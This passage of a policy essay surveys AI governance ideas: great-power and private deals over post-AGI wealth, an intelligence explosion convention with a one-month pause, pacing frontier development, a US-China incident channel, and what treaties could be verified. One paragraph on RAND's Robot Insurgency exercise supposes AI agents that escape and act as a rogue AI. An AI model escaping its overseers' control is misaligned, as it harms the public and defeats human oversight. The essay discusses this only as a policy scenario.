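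Rivals could agree to grow at the same pace and to respond to small violations before either side could make a decisive move. The American and Soviet arms treaties worked similarly, using satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other and had less reason to attack. But Forethought concedes that a country might be able to build the decisive AI technology in secret, which would defeat this approach.

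AI might also make promises more binding. Each country could give AI systems the power to punish violations, including its own, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force to police the deal. Each would then have to verify that the other's system did what its builders claimed and wouldn't mistake an accident for a violation. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of these methods would work, but is fairly unsure. Nobody has tried the methods that depend on AI.

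A more modest deal might cover only certain resources or expire after 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have helped countries sign before they knew what Antarctica was worth. But, as with a ban on space probes, an expiry date could lead both sides to race before the deal ended.

### Grand deals between individuals

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* summarises the same case for acting "early, or never", and the full paper extends it to private deals. Suppose Annie and Bob will both end up with either 100 units of wealth or 10, with equal chances, depending on whether governments auction off resources in space. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't mind it. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if they both become rich, and Annie will pay Bob 8 if they don't. Bob then ends up with 70 or 18, and Annie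 with 130 or 2. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls, but he is cautious enough to value the new gamble as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, compared with 31.6 for the original one.

People could also make deals about moral questions. Someone who would care much more about doing good if moral facts exist could arrange to receive money if an AI arbiter both parties had accepted concluded that they do, and to pay if it concluded that they don't. Both parties would have to trust the arbiter even though nobody can check its answer.

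The main objection to all these deals is that people may sign away enormous wealth before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of state-owned wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and quickly sold theirs for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A similar mistake could be permanent after an intelligence explosion, because people might no longer be able to earn the money back by working.

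Courts might not enforce these deals anyway, because in most countries with English-style common law, people generally can't sign over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Forethought suggests capping stakes at, say, 10% of a person's future claims, and voiding deals that were clearly unwise when made. The cap seems the better protection because it limits the damage without anyone having to judge which deals were unwise. Delaying private deals until such rules exist is also safer than delaying a deal between great powers, since missing a chance to insure one person's wealth matters much less than missing a chance to prevent one country from taking everything.

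### A month to write the rules

In a work in progress published by Forethought, MacAskill proposes an *intelligence explosion convention* that would bring governments together while they still had something to bargain with. A panel of experts would decide when the explosion had begun, using AI test results, investment figures and economic data as guidelines. The panel would have to act before one country became so strong that the others' threats, such as stealing its models or withholding equipment, no longer mattered. But if it acted too early, politicians wouldn't take the danger seriously and AI systems couldn't help the delegates much.

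The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel gave the signal. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal models or do anything similarly aggressive. MacAskill mainly has China and some European countries in mind. He expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, because he doubts it would accept anything else.

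In that month, the delegates would draft treaties on about ten subjects, including limits on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, and the rights of digital beings. They would also have to work out how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and how people would keep economic power once nobody needs their labour.

Delegates with a month to write ten treaties from scratch would have three days for each. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter* suggests that much of the work would have to be done beforehand. The San Francisco conference of 1945 took two months to finish a 9,000-word charter, even though the great powers had agreed on its main points at Dumbarton Oaks the year before. The US State Department had begun planning in 1939. From early 1942, one of its subcommittees met 45 times in nine months, and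 by the end of 1943 an American draft had all the basic features of the final text. A month could be enough to settle the last disputes over finished drafts, and MacAskill hopes that announcing a convention would get people to write those drafts.

The note also shows how domestic politics can undo an international agreement. President Wilson championed the League of Nations, but the Senate kept the United States out of it. Roosevelt and Truman therefore gave leading Republicans a part in planning the UN. Congress insisted on an American veto, so the Soviet Union had to have one as well, and from 1946 it used its veto to keep new members out. A convention that gave the United States a veto would probably have to give China one too.

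Fifty countries signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, 20 days before the first nuclear test. A year later, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, presented the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union blocked it. The plan's failure fits the theory that bargaining gets harder once one side is ahead, but the hostility of the early Cold War could explain it just as well. Van der Merwe and Hadshar spent only 20 hours on their research and call their conclusions tentative.

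The Charter came into force four months after it was signed. If AI progress resumed while legislatures debated the convention's treaties, the treaties could be out of date before they applied. Governments would need interim rules that took effect on the day the pause ended.

Critics also ask why the leading country would stop. MacAskill replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first, and that its politicians might fear the upheaval themselves. These seem plausible reasons to call a convention, but weaker reasons to obey its treaties once the leading country has nothing left to fear. MacAskill suggests that the treaties could move further AI development into an international project, so that no single country gained that much power. He accepts that the plan would fail if the intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, or if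 the leading country was only a few weeks ahead.

One commenter objected that the explosion might never come. Governments waiting for the signal could neglect dangers that build up gradually. The panel could also give the signal because AI had passed some test, even though progress wasn't exploding. Some countries might promise large concessions because they didn't expect to have to make them, and those promises would be hard to enforce.

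### Slowing down without a deal

The convention's pause would be a short form of *pacing*, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. Employees of AI companies called for pacing in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Substack post *America First* describes pacing as slowing AI progress so that safety research, and perhaps the economy, can catch up.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies first accept embedded outside evaluators, then coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and finally seek cooperation between countries. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed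 out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns.

Rivals can easily agree in public, but a company can take only the first step alone. Companies that coordinate their pace may also need the government's permission, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. President Trump showed no interest in a slowdown. CBS News reported that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the voluntary White House accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

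"Pacing" can mean very different policies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would start with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. IFP, a Washington think tank, would support pacing only if companies largely automated AI research and serious risks resulted.

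The most common objection to pacing AI development is that China would take the lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether the United States can pace without losing its lead. He argues that it probably can, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a research lead of a few months.

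A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, since doubling the number of experiments doesn't double progress. The American company could therefore match its rival's pace with about 29% of its computing power (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

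Parrack makes a similar calculation for whole countries. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If China uses half a unit for research, it has half a unit left to run AI in its economy and armed forces. If the United States also uses half a unit for research, it has 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much as China. But the ratio is that high only if all American companies together use no more computing power for research than China does. If three of them each used half a unit, the ratio would be 15.

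Pacing might not even delay companies overall. OpenAI has already lost weeks to forced pauses, and more careful work could avoid some of them. Slower research would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. A rival that stole one could quickly erase much of the American lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that Chinese companies partly depend on American progress. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and buy training material after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would therefore have less to copy. But American companies are also trying to block copying. If they succeed, China will fall further behind at first, but a later American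 slowdown will affect it less.

### When pacing fails

Parrack's argument is weakest if China concentrates its computing power and the United States doesn't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one company enough chips to match the leading American companies. Suppose four American companies split the country's nine units of computing power equally, so that each has 2.25, while China puts its one unit into a single project. If each American company then limits its research to 30% of its share, it uses about 0.68 units, and the Chinese project may overtake them all.

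Export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, are the other main condition. According to Forethought, Parrack thinks most of the danger comes from two failures happening at once, such as slowing research while the controls fail. The size of the initial American advantage is also uncertain. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at about seven to one, while ChinaTalk cites an estimate of 16 to one for the top companies.

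There is a good case against pacing even if the United States would keep its lead. As IFP points out, advanced AI could bring faster economic growth and new cures. A delay would hurt the people who need those cures. A slowdown is worth that harm only if companies use the time to make AI safer, and a cap on research doesn't guarantee that they will. Progress could also jump when the cap ended, because companies would have more chips by then. These arguments are strong against an indefinite slowdown without a plan, but weaker against one that begins when specific safeguards fail and ends when someone independent has checked the repairs.

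People also disagree about how much a Chinese lead would matter. Amodei says it would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. If Bauschard is right, the United States would risk less by slowing down and gain less by racing.

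If the United States slowed down alone, it could also lose leverage, because China would get a slower rival without promising anything in return. Anthropic thinks the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it defends its advantage in computing power. The bargaining example only partly supports this, because as the American lead grows, China should accept worse terms but the United States has less reason to offer a deal.

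### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios and Reuters. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

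An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without requiring either country to slow down. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players' advice depended on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI, and a quick message that some agents had escaped could help settle who was responsible. The government receiving it would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a country that had ordered an attack could also blame runaway AI. The sender could make the message more credible by including technical details that help the other side stop the agents.

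### What each side could check

Rivals can make agreements about many things, but they can verify only a few of them. The table is a rough guide to what one government could learn about another in 2026 without unusual access to its data centres:

| Agreement | What a rival could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Report AI incidents | Whether a warning arrived and matched the damage on its own networks | Incidents that the other side kept secret |
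| Delay public releases | Release dates | Use of the models inside companies |
| Limit the size of training runs | The location and rough size of large data centres, from satellite images | What the chips were computing |
| Pause frontier development for a month | Public announcements | Whether research continued on chips that also served customers |
| Ban dangerous AI research | Published papers | Private research |
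| Share future resources | Little beyond the text of the promise | Whether the winner would keep it |

Limits on training look the most promising of the stricter agreements, because large training runs need many specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of calculations in a training run. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify how they were used. The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier to hide.

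The research ban would be much harder to check. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that harmless AI work is difficult to distinguish from dangerous work. For example, an experiment that makes a medical model cheaper to train might do the same for a model that can design weapons.

The two parts of the proposal depend on each other. Suppose a forbidden training run would take three months on 100,000 chips. A country with 10,000 hidden chips would need 30 months, which would give inspectors time to find them. But if secret research made training ten times more efficient, the country could finish in three months. The treaty would also need a quick way to lower its cap on calculations as methods improved.

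Countries could attend the intelligence explosion convention only if they verifiably paused, so verification would have to work from the first day. Inspectors would need to know which data centres to visit, what records to ask for and how to check them without learning commercial or military secrets. Governments could start with a trial inspection of one data centre in each country, well before anyone has to decide whether an intelligence explosion has begun.
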